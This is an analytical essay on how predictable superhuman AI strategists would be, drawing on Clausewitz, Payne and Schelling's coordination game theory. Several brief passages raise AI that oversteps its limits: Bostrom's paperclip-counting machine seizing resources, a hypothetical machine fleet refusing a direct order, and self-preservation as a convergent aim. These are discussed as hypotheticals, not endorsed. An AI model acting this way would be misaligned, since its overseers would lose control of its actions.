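# Whether strategy can be predicted in a world of superhuman machine intelligence

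## What strategy is and what it would mean to predict it

Strategy is the pursuit of an aim when the result depends on others' choices as well as the strategist's own. A general choosing a road has to consider that the enemy is choosing one too. A firm that cuts its prices gains customers only if its rivals don't cut theirs. Building a bridge can be just as hard, but it isn't strategy in this sense, because the river doesn't respond to the engineers' plans. This report is about how much of strategy anyone could predict if some or all of the strategists were machines that outthink people. That question is hard to answer until it is clear what counts as strategy and what counts as predicting it.

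### Three accounts of strategy

The word "strategy" comes from the Greek for a general, and western European languages adopted it only towards the end of the eighteenth century. Its most famous theorist is the Prussian officer Clausewitz, who in *On War* described war as a duel on a large scale, with each side using force to impose its will on the other. He defined strategy narrowly, as the use of battles to achieve the purpose of the war. Because strategic plans rest largely on conjecture, some of which turns out wrong, he wanted the strategist to travel with the army and keep adjusting the plan. A battle can serve strategy without taking place. If a detachment cuts off a fleeing enemy, who then surrenders without a shot, Clausewitz attributes the surrender to the fight the enemy expected. Rapin (2025), in *Strategy as an Open Concept*, argues that Clausewitz uses a wider idea of strategy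 throughout his writing than his narrow definition suggests, and the example of the surrendering enemy supports this reading.

In *Strategy* (2013), Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war at King's College London, treats strategy as a clash of wills, but not necessarily one between only two sides. He thinks the weaker side often does best by bringing in an ally, as Churchill sought to do with the United States in 1940 so that Britain would survive. The ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu, as Freedman reads him, advises outwitting the enemy, which works well unless the enemy is at least as clever as you are.

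His own tentative definition, in Prospect's *The art of creating power* (2013), is "the art of creating power", meaning that a good strategy gets a better result than the starting resources would suggest. Hurst, in *The Lion versus the Fox*, objects that this helps strategists judge outcomes but gives them little guidance in improving them. It also makes forecasting difficult, because anyone who predicts the outcome by counting troops or money will be wrong by whatever amount strategy (or luck) added.

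Kenneth Payne, also of King's College London, defines strategy as "the purposeful use of violence for political ends" on the opening page of his 2018 book, as quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Psychology of Strategy & Strategy, Evolution, and War*. The definition is broad enough to include chimpanzees, which attack other chimpanzees to keep food and mates, and this suits Payne's larger claim that strategy grew out of primate evolution. But it excludes much of statecraft, or covers it only at a stretch. *Strategy Making*, the introduction to a global history of strategic practice, counts dynastic marriages, bribes and the surrender of territory among the tools of strategy. In the truce of 1547, for example, the emperor Charles V paid the Ottoman ruler Süleyman I what Charles called a gift of honour and the Turks called tribute. Under Payne's definition, that payment is part of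 strategy only to the extent that Ottoman armies backed the demand.

These accounts all involve another party whose choices help decide the result. This report uses "strategy" broadly to mean choosing actions in pursuit of an aim when the result also depends on the choices of others. A machine might get its way by trade or persuasion without hurting anyone, and a definition that excluded this would settle several disputes by definition alone. The drawback of the broad definition is that it also includes trivial cases, such as two strangers trying to pass each other on a pavement.

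Some behavior still falls short of strategy. *Strategy*, a review of Freedman's book in Reviews in History, reports that he credits chimpanzees with deception and coalition-building but denies that ant warfare is strategic. The review treats having options as vital to his concept of strategy. Here, a machine counts as choosing if its actions depend on its aim and on what it expects others to do, whether or not it is conscious.

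### Two small games

Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. A game is a formal description of who the players are, what each can do, and what payoff each gets from every combination of choices. A payoff is a number for how much a player wants the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes in its definition that the players' choices may produce an outcome none of them intended.

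Suppose that two friends must meet in a city tomorrow and cannot talk beforehand. Each can go to the station or the museum, and each gets 1 if they choose the same place and 0 if they do not. If your friend goes to the station with probability *p*, then going to the station is worth *p* to you on average and going to the museum is worth 1 − *p*, so the station is better whenever *p* is above one half. Both going to the station is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Both going to the museum is another. There is also a worse equilibrium in which each tosses a coin and they meet half the time. Neither gains by switching, because both places are worth one half against a coin-tosser. With ten places there are ten equilibria in which the friends always meet, but two people who choose at random meet one time in ten.

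People can often choose among the ten even though the mathematics gives no basis for doing so. Thomas Schelling, the economist who devised the exercise, told Steelman in *Thomas Schelling* that he had tried it on people in the 1950s with New York as the city. Many were students, and a large share named the information desk at Grand Central Station. Most New England students then attended single-sex colleges, New York was where they met their dates, and their trains came in at Grand Central. Students he asked decades later almost never gave that answer. Game theorists call such a conspicuous choice a focal point. To predict this one, a forecaster in 1955 needed to know about trains and dating, which are not part of the payoffs.

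Each friend also has to think about the other's thinking. She is wondering where you will go and what you expect of her, so it doesn't help to ask where she would go if left to herself. This reasoning about each other's reasoning forms a regress that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2022) describes as endless. It draws on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and reason from them.

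A message would help, but it has to create common knowledge, which means that each friend knows what it says, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. If a stranger slips each friend a private note that reads "museum", neither knows that the other has a note, so each may still hesitate. If a loudspeaker announces "museum" while they stand side by side, the message becomes common knowledge. LessWrong's *Common knowledge* adds that truly establishing common knowledge is rather hard.

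The other game, *Matching Pennies*, comes from a dictionary of games. Two children play it to settle who does the chores. Each hides a penny, heads or tails up, and they reveal the coins together. One child, "Same", wins if the coins match, and the other, "Different", wins if they do not. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the two payoffs always add up to zero. This makes it a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss. The friends in the city won or lost together, so their game was not zero-sum.

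Suppose that Same shows heads with probability *p*. If Different shows tails, she wins with probability *p* and loses with probability 1 − *p*, so tails is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 to her. Heads is worth 1 − 2*p*. If Same shows heads 60 per cent of the time, a Different who notices can always show tails and win an average of 0.2 a round. Same can prevent such losses only by setting *p* = ½, and the same calculation applies to Different. In the only equilibrium, both therefore choose at random with even odds. The average payoff is then zero, which is the most that either child can guarantee (the minimax value).

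A perfect player of this game has a plan that anyone can write down and an average result that anyone can work out, but her next move is random. She doesn't need a theory of mind, which is useful only to a child who wants to exploit an opponent's habits. Real children do have habits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes whether it is rational to choose as game theory prescribes from whether game theory predicts what people do.

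### Five things one might predict

"Can strategy be predicted?" is several questions at once. A campaign that Clausewitz admired, Frederick the Great's of 1760 against the Austrian commander Daun, helps to pull them apart. One might try to predict:

1. The strategist's next move. Frederick tried to get round Daun's right flank, then his left, then his right again, and Daun would have given a good deal to know which was coming.
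2. Its plan, meaning the rule that connects the moves and adapts them to what the enemy does. Frederick kept a small force concentrated and constantly moving, so that it could meet the enemy on equal terms at any point. An officer could know this and have no idea where the army would be on Thursday.
3. Its aims. Frederick wanted to hold Silesia under a well-guaranteed peace.
4. The result. He got his peace, though this was as much a fact about Daun and about European politics as about Frederick.
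5. The limits on what it can achieve. Frederick ruled a small state and could not have been an Alexander. His army dragged thousands of waggons over wretched roads, and no brilliance at headquarters would have let it cross Silesia in an afternoon.

Predicting one item correctly is little evidence that the others can be predicted. The friends in the city know each other's aims perfectly and may still fail to meet. When perfect players play matching pennies, the next move is the item that can't be predicted. But a mistake about aims tends to make every prediction based on it wrong. *Strategy Making* argues that the West failed to see how many people al-Qaeda and the Islamic State could mobilise partly because of a habit of reading politics as the pursuit of secular, material interests.

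A prediction about a result should specify the date at which the result is judged. A forecaster who expected Napoleon to win at Borodino in 1812 was right about the battle but would have been badly misled about the war, which left him stranded in Russia with winter coming on. Freedman likens strategy to a soap opera rather than a three-act play, because whoever wins the election then has to run the country. Predicting limits is a different task. One can set a bound on how far an army can march by knowing about roads and horses, without knowing anything about its commander.

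A prediction also doesn't have to be certain. It is useful if it beats the guess of someone who knows only the rules, which with ten meeting places is right one time in ten. Unlike the weather, though, players may hear the forecast and react to it. If both friends are told that they will meet at the museum, they will, since neither gains by going elsewhere once the other believes it. But if a forecaster announces that Same will show heads, Same has good reason to show tails. In matching pennies, the only public forecast that stays correct once the players hear it is even odds. Much of real strategy mixes the two games, because a strategist has partners who want it to be predictable and opponents who profit when it is.

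Frederick based his own forecasts on his knowledge of the opposing commander. He pitched camps that eyewitnesses later called imprudent, and he marched his army in full view of the Austrians, often within range of their guns. Clausewitz held that the camps and marches were safe enough because Frederick correctly understood how Daun, the Austrian commander, drew up his army, the responsibility that weighed on him, and his character. It is not obvious what would replace that knowledge if the opposing commander were a machine.

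### Superhuman machine intelligence

A superhuman machine intelligence is a machine that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning. The definition covers only the machine's abilities, not its goals. It also requires much more than superhuman ability at one task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is superhuman at chess but may be unable to do anything else. Air University Press' *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, a review of Payne's book, reports that he similarly distinguishes the narrow, "tactical" AI already in military use from a future general kind.

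By October 2026 machines are superhuman in many closed games, where the rules are fixed and nobody disputes who won. Chess programs passed the best human players in the 1990s, and Go programs did so in the 2010s. The newer general-purpose systems grew out of language models, which developers first train to predict human text and then adjust to follow instructions and solve tasks. The strongest now outperform human experts on several hard tests, some of which seemed out of machines' reach only a year or two ago. People who accept the same test scores still disagree about whether any system is superhuman in all areas. War and diplomacy are not closed games, because their players can change the rules or bring in new players, and sometimes cannot agree afterwards on who won.

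### Five positions

There are five positions on what people could foresee about a superhuman machine. The first is that strategy is a product of evolved human psychology, so a machine without that history will reach decisions that people cannot work out by imagining themselves in its place. The second is that every strategist, however able, needs others to act with it or give way to it, and must remain readable enough for them to do so. The third is that people can foresee a superior mind's results but not its moves, much as a beginner can be sure of losing to a champion without knowing how. The fourth is that some behaviour follows from capability alone, because certain means, such as resources and staying in existence, serve almost any aim. The fifth is that no intelligence, whether the machine or the people trying to predict it, can foresee very far, because small errors grow and other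 agents keep making choices.

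## The case that strategy comes from evolved human psychology

Kenneth Payne gives the fullest version of the first position. In *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, Payne (2015) introduced a paper he had written with Kareem Ayoub on how artificial intelligence would shape strategy. His book *Strategy, Evolution, and War* followed in 2018. His journal article *Artificial Intelligence* (Payne, 2018) argues that only two changes have ever fundamentally altered strategy. The first was a leap in human cognition some 100,000 years ago, which brought language, rich social life and empathy. The second is AI. Gunpowder, steam and even nuclear weapons changed how people fought, but human minds still made the decisions.

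### How fighting might have shaped the mind

Payne's account starts with fights between small groups of early humans. The larger side usually wins, and its advantage is greater than the difference in numbers. In an Oxford talk, *Strategy Evolves from apes to Artificial Intelligence*, Payne explained this with the laws of combat that Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. Suppose ten fighters meet five who are just as good. If they pair off in duels, the two sides lose people at the same rate, and five of the ten are left. In a melee, several fighters can gang up on one, so each side loses people in proportion to the number of enemies still standing. With *A* fighters on one side and *B* on the other, *A* falls at a rate *kB* and *B* at a rate *kA*. Both *A*² and *B*² then fall at the same rate, 2*kAB*, so the difference between them never changes. The ten win with √(100 − 25) left, or nearly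 nine. Payne warned that this is an abstraction, but it shows why belonging to a big group would be an advantage.

Surprise gives a small group the same advantage for a few minutes. Chimpanzees patrolling a neighbouring group's territory typically attack when they outnumber their victims about ten to one, and otherwise retreat in silence. In the war at Gombe, Tanzania, one group almost completely destroyed another over several years.

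Human groups grew much larger than kinship alone would explain. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primates with a larger neocortex live in larger groups, and extending that trend to humans gives a group of about 150. Living among that many people, most of them not close relatives, takes theory of mind, because each person has to judge who can be trusted and who is bluffing. The same ability helps people read an enemy's intentions and deceive him. Payne proposes that the threat of war made large groups, and the minds that could manage them, worth having.

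Members of large groups are also tempted to hang back while others fight. Payne, following Samuel Bowles and Peter Turchin, argues that frequent war made groups watch their members and weed out shirkers. He thinks a trace of this survives in experiments where people cooperate with a stranger they will never meet again, even though they would gain more by cheating. Anthony Lopez, the political scientist featured in Washington State University's *Why do we wage war?*, similarly thinks that people's intuitions about how to behave when their country is under threat probably come from adaptations to an older, more warlike life.

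### Esteem, emotion and good enough

On this view, presidents and generals make decisions with minds that evolved in small bands, and the wish for esteem is much of what drives them. T. Greer, reviewing two of Payne's books in The Strategy Bridge, describes a memo from the Vietnam War that Payne uses as evidence. In it, an official in Lyndon Johnson's administration estimated that avoiding humiliation was 70 per cent of the reason for escalating. Keeping South Vietnam out of Chinese hands and giving its people a freer life made up the other 30 per cent.

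Emotion also affects strategy. Angry people grow surer of their beliefs, so an angry leader calculates differently from a sad one. People are also loss averse, so they will suffer more to keep something than to gain it. Payne uses this to explain Clausewitz's view that defence is stronger than attack, arguing that soldiers fight harder for what they already hold. When their goals conflict, people satisfice, settling for a good enough outcome rather than looking for the best one.

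Nuclear weapons are a hard test for this account, because some theorists of the 1950s and 1960s hoped to base decisions about their use on unemotional calculation. Payne argues that this largely failed. He grants that Kennedy was deliberate and calculating in the Cuban missile crisis, but the records show people who were frightened, confused and working out what to do as they went. He thinks game theory never took the emotion out of strategy, but that AI will.

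### Why a machine would be different

Aaron Cross, the army major who reviewed the 2018 book for Air University Press, finds three reasons in it to expect a general machine intelligence to strategise in unfamiliar ways. The machine would lack the survival instinct that did so much to shape human evolution, and it would not need to live socially as people do. Without that instinct or that need, it would maximise its reward, the score its designers set it to increase, by looking for perfect solutions where a person would settle for adequate ones. Payne's article also makes this last point, saying that "AIs don't readily fudge, satisfice or understand the notion of 'good enough'."

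In his talk Payne illustrated it with an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone asks a machine to check that there are 100 paperclips in a pile. It counts 100, but it might have miscounted, so it counts again. If each count independently has a one per cent chance of being wrong, the machine is 99 per cent sure after one count and at least 99.99 per cent sure after two that agree. A person would stop there, but the machine never reaches 100 per cent, so there is always something to gain from another count. In Bostrom's scenario it ends up seizing the resources of the universe to keep counting.

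The strange behaviour comes from leaving out something that people care about, namely time and everything else the resources could be used for, so it isn't obvious that optimising is at fault. Suppose that the time and resources used in each count are worth a thousandth as much as a right answer. The second count is worth making because it raises the chance of being right by about a hundredth, but the third isn't, because it adds less than a ten-thousandth. An optimiser instructed to take the value of that time and those resources into account would stop after two counts, much as a person would.

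Payne answers that designers will always leave something out. His example is the rules of engagement for a machine in combat. Soldiers often fudge a hard choice about whom to spare and work out afterwards which principle they followed. A machine's rules have to exist beforehand, and Payne doubts that any set of rules could cover every contingency. His doubt seems right for rules written out one by one, but it applies less clearly to a machine that learns what people want from examples, as people do from each other.

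### What people want, and when

Payne worries mostly about machines that serve people, not machines that turn on them. He treats this as a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to do what you would have wanted. Armies already face this problem. Under what the British call mission command, a commander states the aim and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Subordinates need good judgement to do this, and Payne asks whether a machine could have it.

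Payne's example is wounded prestige. People often don't know what they want from a conflict, or how badly they want it, until the fighting has started. An insult can make a minor quarrel matter much more to them, and it can make soldiers fight harder. A machine indifferent to prestige might not react to the insult. Payne asks whether the machine should act on what people wanted at the outset, what they want now, or what it infers they will want later.

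Suppose a government sends a machine-run fleet to escort merchant ships through a strait, with orders to avoid a wider war. A rival captures one of the uncrewed escorts and parades it on television. The loss is trivial under the original orders, so a fleet that served the ministers' original wishes would carry on. But the ministers are now furious, and a fleet that served their present wishes would attack. In a month, with their ports under blockade, they may regret attacking, and a fleet that acted on its forecast of that regret might refuse a direct order. Each of these could count as obedience. A human admiral would face the same choice, but he would probably feel the insult too, and the rival could take that into account. To predict the fleet, the rival would have to know which of these wishes its designers had told it to serve.

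This also weakens one of Payne's own forecasts. He expects AI to favour the attacker, partly because the attacker has the initiative and machines act fast, and partly because a machine would lack the extra resolve that human defenders show in holding on to what they already have. But a machine that served its owners faithfully would treat losses as they do and defend just as stubbornly. The argument from speed is unaffected, but the argument from resolve works only if the machine departs from its owners' wishes, which is the failure Payne wants designers to prevent.

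### How well does the evolutionary story hold up?

Greer mainly objects that Payne offers no testable hypotheses or models. Payne criticises theories that treat states as rational actors but doesn't say what should replace them. Greer asks, for instance, why Greek norms of honour governed the first ten years of the war between Athens and Sparta but had so little influence later. Even when every strategist is human, a forecaster who knows that leaders care about honour still needs to know when it will outweigh fear or interest. Payne is open about these limits, and Ryan Shaffer, who called the book highly speculative in a 2019 review in Joint Force Quarterly, gives him credit for saying so.

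The evidence for early war is thin as well. Greer points out that archaeologists find many signs of war from the Mesolithic but far fewer from the Pleistocene, when humans first evolved. Surveys of foraging societies suggest that 10 to 15 per cent had no experience of war when anthropologists first met them. In his talk, Payne supported the opposite view with figures from a hunter-gatherer community in California in the 1840s, which had 1,450 violent deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 0.33 battle deaths per 100,000 for the world in 2007. But California was passing from Mexico to the United States in that decade, so the community's death rate is weak evidence of how violent life was tens of thousands of years earlier.

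Greer also finds the explanation of why people don't shirk unsatisfactory. The safety of a large group explains why someone would want to belong to it, but not why he would risk his life for people who share few of his genes. Payne's answer in the talk, that groups at war punish shirkers, partly meets this objection, but it leaves unexplained why anyone would take on the trouble and danger of punishing them.

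I don't think Payne's broader view of human strategy depends on this argument, because Johnson would still have feared humiliation even if human mind-reading had evolved through child-rearing. Payne himself later gave up part of the argument. In *Will machines make strategy?*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay released as a recording in November 2024, he lists hunting large animals, raising helpless babies and resisting violent males as possible origins of mind-reading, and calls them all plausible.

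The objection about culture is more serious. Cross thinks the book's weakest part is its reliance on three Western cases: ancient Greece, Clausewitz and the Napoleonic wars, and the nuclear age. He says Payne admits as much. Greer asks whether Payne's psychology of strategy is just the psychology of Western strategy. He cites research suggesting that optimism bias, the tendency to overrate one's chances, differs between East Asian and Western populations. If some of the habits that shape strategy are learned rather than inherited, a machine might learn them too.

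Another objection is that Payne expects too much of machines. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that command in war takes abduction, which means reasoning from limited evidence to the explanation that best fits it. Machine learning relies on induction, or generalising from past cases, and they hold that no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction. If they are right about every possible machine, there will be no superhuman strategist to predict. But their argument is about machine learning as they describe it, and it doesn't address how a machine that did outthink people would behave.

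### From psychological to alien

Payne makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that psychological factors such as esteem and emotion help shape human strategy. The second is that strategy without a human mind behind it must be alien. The Vietnam memo is evidence for the first claim, but it doesn't show what a mind indifferent to humiliation would have done.

Payne's argument that machines would be alien strategists also depends on the premise that the conduct we recognise as strategic comes from the evolved mind rather than the situation, and that a machine could not acquire it in some other way. This is doubtful for some of the conduct he describes. Concentrating force against a weaker enemy works because of Lanchester's arithmetic, which holds for chimpanzees and generals and would hold for machines fighting the same kind of battle. Payne himself thinks technology has since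 disrupted this arithmetic, most of all with nuclear weapons. The premise is much more plausible for escalating a war to save face, which makes little sense without some concern for standing. But a machine might protect its reputation simply because other players treat it better when it has a good one.

Even if the premise holds, an alien mind may still be predictable. Payne's talk describes a 2014 study in which chimpanzees played a version of matching pennies. They came closer than people to the mathematical solution and adjusted quickly when the payoffs changed. Payne's explanation is that people try to read each other's minds, while the chimpanzees respond to the payoffs, but the result would also fit people simply being bad at choosing at random. If he is right, the players with less human-like minds were easier to describe with mathematics. Their next choice would still have been hard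 to guess, but a forecaster who knew only the payoffs would have predicted how often they made each choice more accurately than how often people did.

Loss aversion may also make humans harder to predict than machines. Suppose a defender would gain 10 from winning a province but lose 20 if it were taken from him, and must sacrifice 15 to hold it. He fights, while a machine that values the province at 10 either way gives it up. A rival can predict the machine's choice from that one value, though it still has to learn the value. The human's choice also depends on whether he already thinks of the province as his. Payne's argument does support the warning that knowing an opponent's character, as Frederick the Great knew Daun's, may be worth little against a machine.

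### How Payne's view has moved

Payne (2016), in *Strategy, creativity and artificial intelligence*, argued that machines would be good strategists, but not any time soon. Payne (2021), in *Minds Make Strategy*, stressed what they couldn't do. He held that AI makes no attempt to understand other minds, so it was much worse at judging intentions in anything as open-ended as strategy than at predicting what would happen in "toy universes" such as a poker game.

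Language models changed Payne's mind about this. In the Engelsberg Ideas essay, he describes asking one whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Its training data ended in the summer of 2021, months before the invasion, and nine times out of ten it answered that an invasion was "likely", which meant roughly 60 to 79 per cent on the scale he gave it. Its reasons included Putin's secrecy and his sensitivity to slights. It also raised objections to part of the psychological portrait of Putin by Fiona Hill, a leading analyst of Russia. This is a weak test because it covers only one war, and Payne knew the outcome when he wrote the questions, so his wording could have hinted at the answer.

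The reference to slights matters more for Payne's theory than the forecast does. In 2018 he worried that a machine without pride might fail to respond to a provocation as its owners would want. This machine presumably had no pride, yet it used a person's pride to predict what he would do. Payne's explanation is that language carries a model of human minds, so a system that learns from enough of it absorbs some human psychology. He cites a study in which anxious wording made a model's later judgements more biased, as it might a person's. Language models learn from writing, which his 2018 book had already called the first real "AI" because it let people store strategic thought outside their heads.

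Payne says machines still differ from us in that they have no bodies or feelings and can reverse an opinion without embarrassment. He calls the result "both eerily familiar and oddly alien". An abstract for one of his talks at the University of Oxford describes a "machine psychology" that has biases and mental shortcuts, like human psychology, but is otherwise very different. By then he was running experiments. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) concluded from simulated nuclear crises that the leading models "understand that strategy is psychology".

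A machine that partly resembles humans could be harder to predict than the wholly alien one in the 2018 book. People would know not to predict an obviously strange machine by asking what they would do in its place. They will probably try this with a machine that talks about pride and fear as they do, and their predictions will often be right, but they may have no way to tell from the conversation when the next one will be wrong. The resemblance may not last, either. It comes from human text, and further training to win by whatever means work could remove the human habits that get in the way.

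## The case that every strategist depends on others

Payne expected a machine to be a strange strategist partly because it would not need to live among others as people do. According to the second of the five positions, this hardly matters, because strategy is social whether the strategists are people or machines. A player whose result depends on someone else's choice has to form some expectation of that choice, as each of the friends trying to meet in a city did.

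Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) also used "strategy" in this broad sense, to distinguish games of strategy from games of skill and games of chance. A game of strategy requires choices and results but not pride, fear or upbringing, so two programs bidding against each other in an auction are playing one as fully as two generals are.

Enemies depend on each other too. Schelling thought that two sides have completely opposed interests only in a war of extermination, if then. In any other war, both sides would rather avoid some of the same outcomes, so "winning" means doing well by one's own values, not just doing better than the enemy. He compared this to a strike, which hasn't succeeded if it destroys the employer. A machine fighting people or another machine would usually gain something if both sides stopped at the same line, which they can do only if both recognise it.

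### What intelligence can't supply

Suppose two players must each open one of *n* doors that look alike, and they win only if they open the same one. They can't communicate, and nothing in their past singles out a door. Each can only choose at random, so they win with probability 1/*n*. This is true even if both are perfect reasoners, because there is no fact about the doors for them to discover.

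People match more often when the options have names. If a share *p*₁ of the population picks the first option, *p*₂ the second and so on, then two people drawn at random both pick the first with probability *p*₁², and their chance of matching on any option is the sum of the squares of all the shares. This chance is lowest, at 1/*n*, when people spread evenly over the *n* options, and it rises as they concentrate on one.

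Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they and a partner gave the same answer. Of the 42 who answered, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. Two people answering in these proportions would match with probability (6/7)² + (1/7)² = 37/49, or about 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if each tossed a coin. People say heads because "heads or tails" is the usual order and they expect others to know that, though nothing else makes heads a better answer than tails.

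Schelling called his sample unscientific. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden later asked similar questions in controlled experiments (*The Nature of Salience*, 1994), and Janssen reports the results in *Focal Points* (1997). When participants tried to match a partner, the chance that two of them picked at random gave the same answer was 0.80 for a car manufacturer, 0.79 for a mountain and 0.51 for a year. That chance can't exceed the share who gave the most common answer, so at least 80% must have named the same manufacturer. Participants who had no partner to match agreed much less often, so those with partners were choosing answers they thought a partner would also choose, not just the first that came to mind. No question got the same answer from everybody.

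Some focal points require very little cultural knowledge. When Schelling asked people to try to choose the same positive number, two-fifths chose 1, although people who were only asked to write down a number gave all sorts of answers. He reasoned that there are many candidates for a favourite number but only one smallest number. A machine that could count might find that answer as easily as a person. It would be less likely to find "heads" if it had never met the phrase "heads or tails". Schelling wrote that "Poets may do better than logicians at this game". He thought people usually had to use imagination to find a clue before they could apply logic to it.

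By Janssen's account, the philosopher David Gauthier tried in 1975 to prove that rational players should choose whatever stands out. His two players want to meet at one of two London stations, Marylebone or St Pancras, and each gets 5 if they do. St Pancras stands out because one player is coming from Leicester, and more trains from Leicester go there. Gauthier held that each player is really choosing between going to the station that stands out and ignoring the difference, which amounts to tossing a coin. If both go to the station that stands out, each gets 5. Any other combination gives each an average of 2.5, so Gauthier concluded that both should go to St Pancras.

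Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, pointed out a third plan, to seek the station that does not stand out. If both players follow it, they also get 5 each, so there are again two equally good solutions, and the payoffs don't favor either. More intelligence doesn't help here, and might only make the players think of the third plan sooner.

Sharper senses have the same limit. The economist Michael Bacharach imagined two people trying to pick the same block from a set of ten. Two blocks are yellow and eight are red, and anyone who looks closely will see that one of the red blocks has a wavy grain. If both players choose a yellow block, they match half the time. A player who notices the grain could choose the wavy block instead, but they will match only if the other player has noticed it too. If the chance of that is *v*, the wavy block is the better choice only when *v* is above one half.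 A machine that could see a million differences between the blocks would still have to base its choice on the few its partner was likely to notice.

Knowing more can be a handicap. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two parachutists need to meet, and neither likes walking. The first knows where the second has landed, the second doesn't know where the first is, and both know this. Nearly everyone in the informed role walked the whole way, while most in the uninformed role stayed where they were. A machine that could locate everyone but that no one could locate might also have to do the walking, if it too needed to meet.

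### Conventions and the folk theorem

Most coordination between people rests on existing habits. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis built on Schelling's work and analysed a convention as a regularity in how people act in a recurring situation. Nearly everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as they do, and all of this is common knowledge. Another regularity would have worked too. Driving on the left is a convention in Britain because a driver there wants to be on the left only if everyone else is, and driving on the right works well in France.

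Lewis's analysis doesn't require the parties to be human. It also explains why a convention is easy to predict once you have seen it in operation but impossible to deduce beforehand. A visitor from another planet could work out that a country needs a rule about which side of the road to drive on, but would have to watch the traffic to learn which side.

Repeated dealings often widen the range of plausible outcomes, even though they give players a past to learn from and a future to protect. Suppose two crews fish the same lake, and each season both choose whether to hold back or overfish. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both overfish, each gets 1. If only one overfishes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a single season, overfishing is better for each crew whatever the other does, so both overfish.

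Now suppose that each season is followed by another with probability *d*. The crews could hold back as long as both have always done so, and overfish for ever once either breaks the arrangement. A crew that breaks it gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later season. The expected number of later seasons is *d*/(1 − *d*), so holding back is an equilibrium whenever 2*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, or equivalently when *d* is at least one third.

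But many other arrangements are also equilibria. The crews might agree that the first will overfish every fourth season while the second holds back. On average the first then gets 3.25 a season and the second 2.25. The second crew goes along with this as long as the chance of another season is above about 61 per cent, because it would get only 1 a season if the arrangement collapsed. The same arrangement with the roles reversed is another equilibrium, and so is both crews overfishing every season.

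The general result is called the folk theorem, because game theorists knew of it before anyone published it. If the players can see what the others have done and care enough about the future, then any pattern of average payoffs they could produce between them can arise in some equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as it gives each player more than the others could hold that player down to. Each fishing crew can be held down to 1. Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020), in *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games*, proved a version for players who start out not knowing the true state of the world and learn about it from noisy private signals.

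A forecaster who knows the crews' payoffs, and knows that they are perfectly rational and patient, can rule out an average payoff below 1 but little else. Replacing the crews with superhuman machines leaves the same long list of equilibria. To narrow that list, the forecaster has to find out what the crews have done before, or what each has reason to think the other expects.

When the crews are exactly alike, as in this example, perfect reasoners might pick the fair arrangement, in which both hold back. But if one crew has the bigger boat or was there first, then equal catches, equal profits and catches in proportion to the boats could all pass for fair. The answers Schelling's respondents gave to problems of this kind depended heavily on how he described them. When two people had to divide $100 without communicating, and would get nothing if their claims totalled more than $100, 36 out of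 40 asked for $50. He also told pairs with incomes of $100 and $150 that they had to raise $25 in tax between them. Twelve of those 16 respondents chose shares of $10 and $15, in proportion to income. Mathematically this is the same problem, since it could be described as each person paying $25 and the pair then dividing a refund of $25. When he added details such as family size and spending habits, most people went back to an equal split.

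### Starting without a shared culture

Two minds that share no culture can still build a convention if they meet repeatedly. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) works out how players who want the same thing should build one when they start with no shared labels for their options.

Two players sit in separate rooms, each with two buttons. Each button in one room matches one button in the other, but neither player knows which. After every round, both learn whether they matched. If they missed, they will miss again if both switch buttons or both stay put. Exactly one of them has to switch, but they have no way to tell which one should. Their best option is to each choose at random, which gives them a probability of ½ of matching in each round. The expected number of rounds until they match, *E*, satisfies *E* = 1 + ½*E*, so *E* = 2. The chance that they still haven't matched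 after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. Once they match, they can keep matching by pressing the same buttons.

With three buttons each, the players match sooner on average, even though they have more ways to miss. They match in the first round with probability one third. If they miss, their choices came from two of the three matching pairs, so both players can work out which pair is left and press it, which guarantees a match in the second round. The average is ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 2 = 1⅔ rounds. The failed first round gives them a focal point that doesn't depend on biology or upbringing.

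Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, objected that this doesn't get rid of convention entirely. Once the players with two buttons have matched, they can stay matched either by both repeating their choices or by both switching every round. Reason alone doesn't favour repeating, and if one repeats while the other switches, they miss. (With three buttons reason does favour repeating, because the pair that matched is now different from the other two.) They also adapted a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose that, by one player's standards, the other player's words for the buttons swap meanings at a certain moment. When both then try to do the same thing as before, they miss, and each can accuse the other of having changed.

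They raise a similar doubt about players who learn by updating probabilities. Such a player learns to predict a partner's choices only if it initially gave some probability to the partner's actual strategy. If it has ruled out that the partner will press the right-hand button forever, it can watch the partner do so a thousand times and still expect a change in the next round.

Goyal and Janssen are right that rationality alone doesn't guarantee coordination. But the difficulty they describe is the problem of induction, which any mind has to overcome to learn from experience. Two machines that had both learned to deal with the physical world would probably both favor simple patterns, and "do what worked last time" is among the simplest. If they disagreed at first about whether to repeat or switch, they would find out in the next round and could try again.

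So non-human minds can coordinate without shared biology if they have a shared history or a channel of communication, though experiments would have to show whether present AI systems can coordinate with strangers. The history can be very short, as in the example of the three buttons. A channel requires slightly more than a physical connection, because both parties have to attach the same meaning to the signals. Agreeing on a meaning is itself a coordination problem, which they can solve in the same way, by trying signals and keeping those that work.

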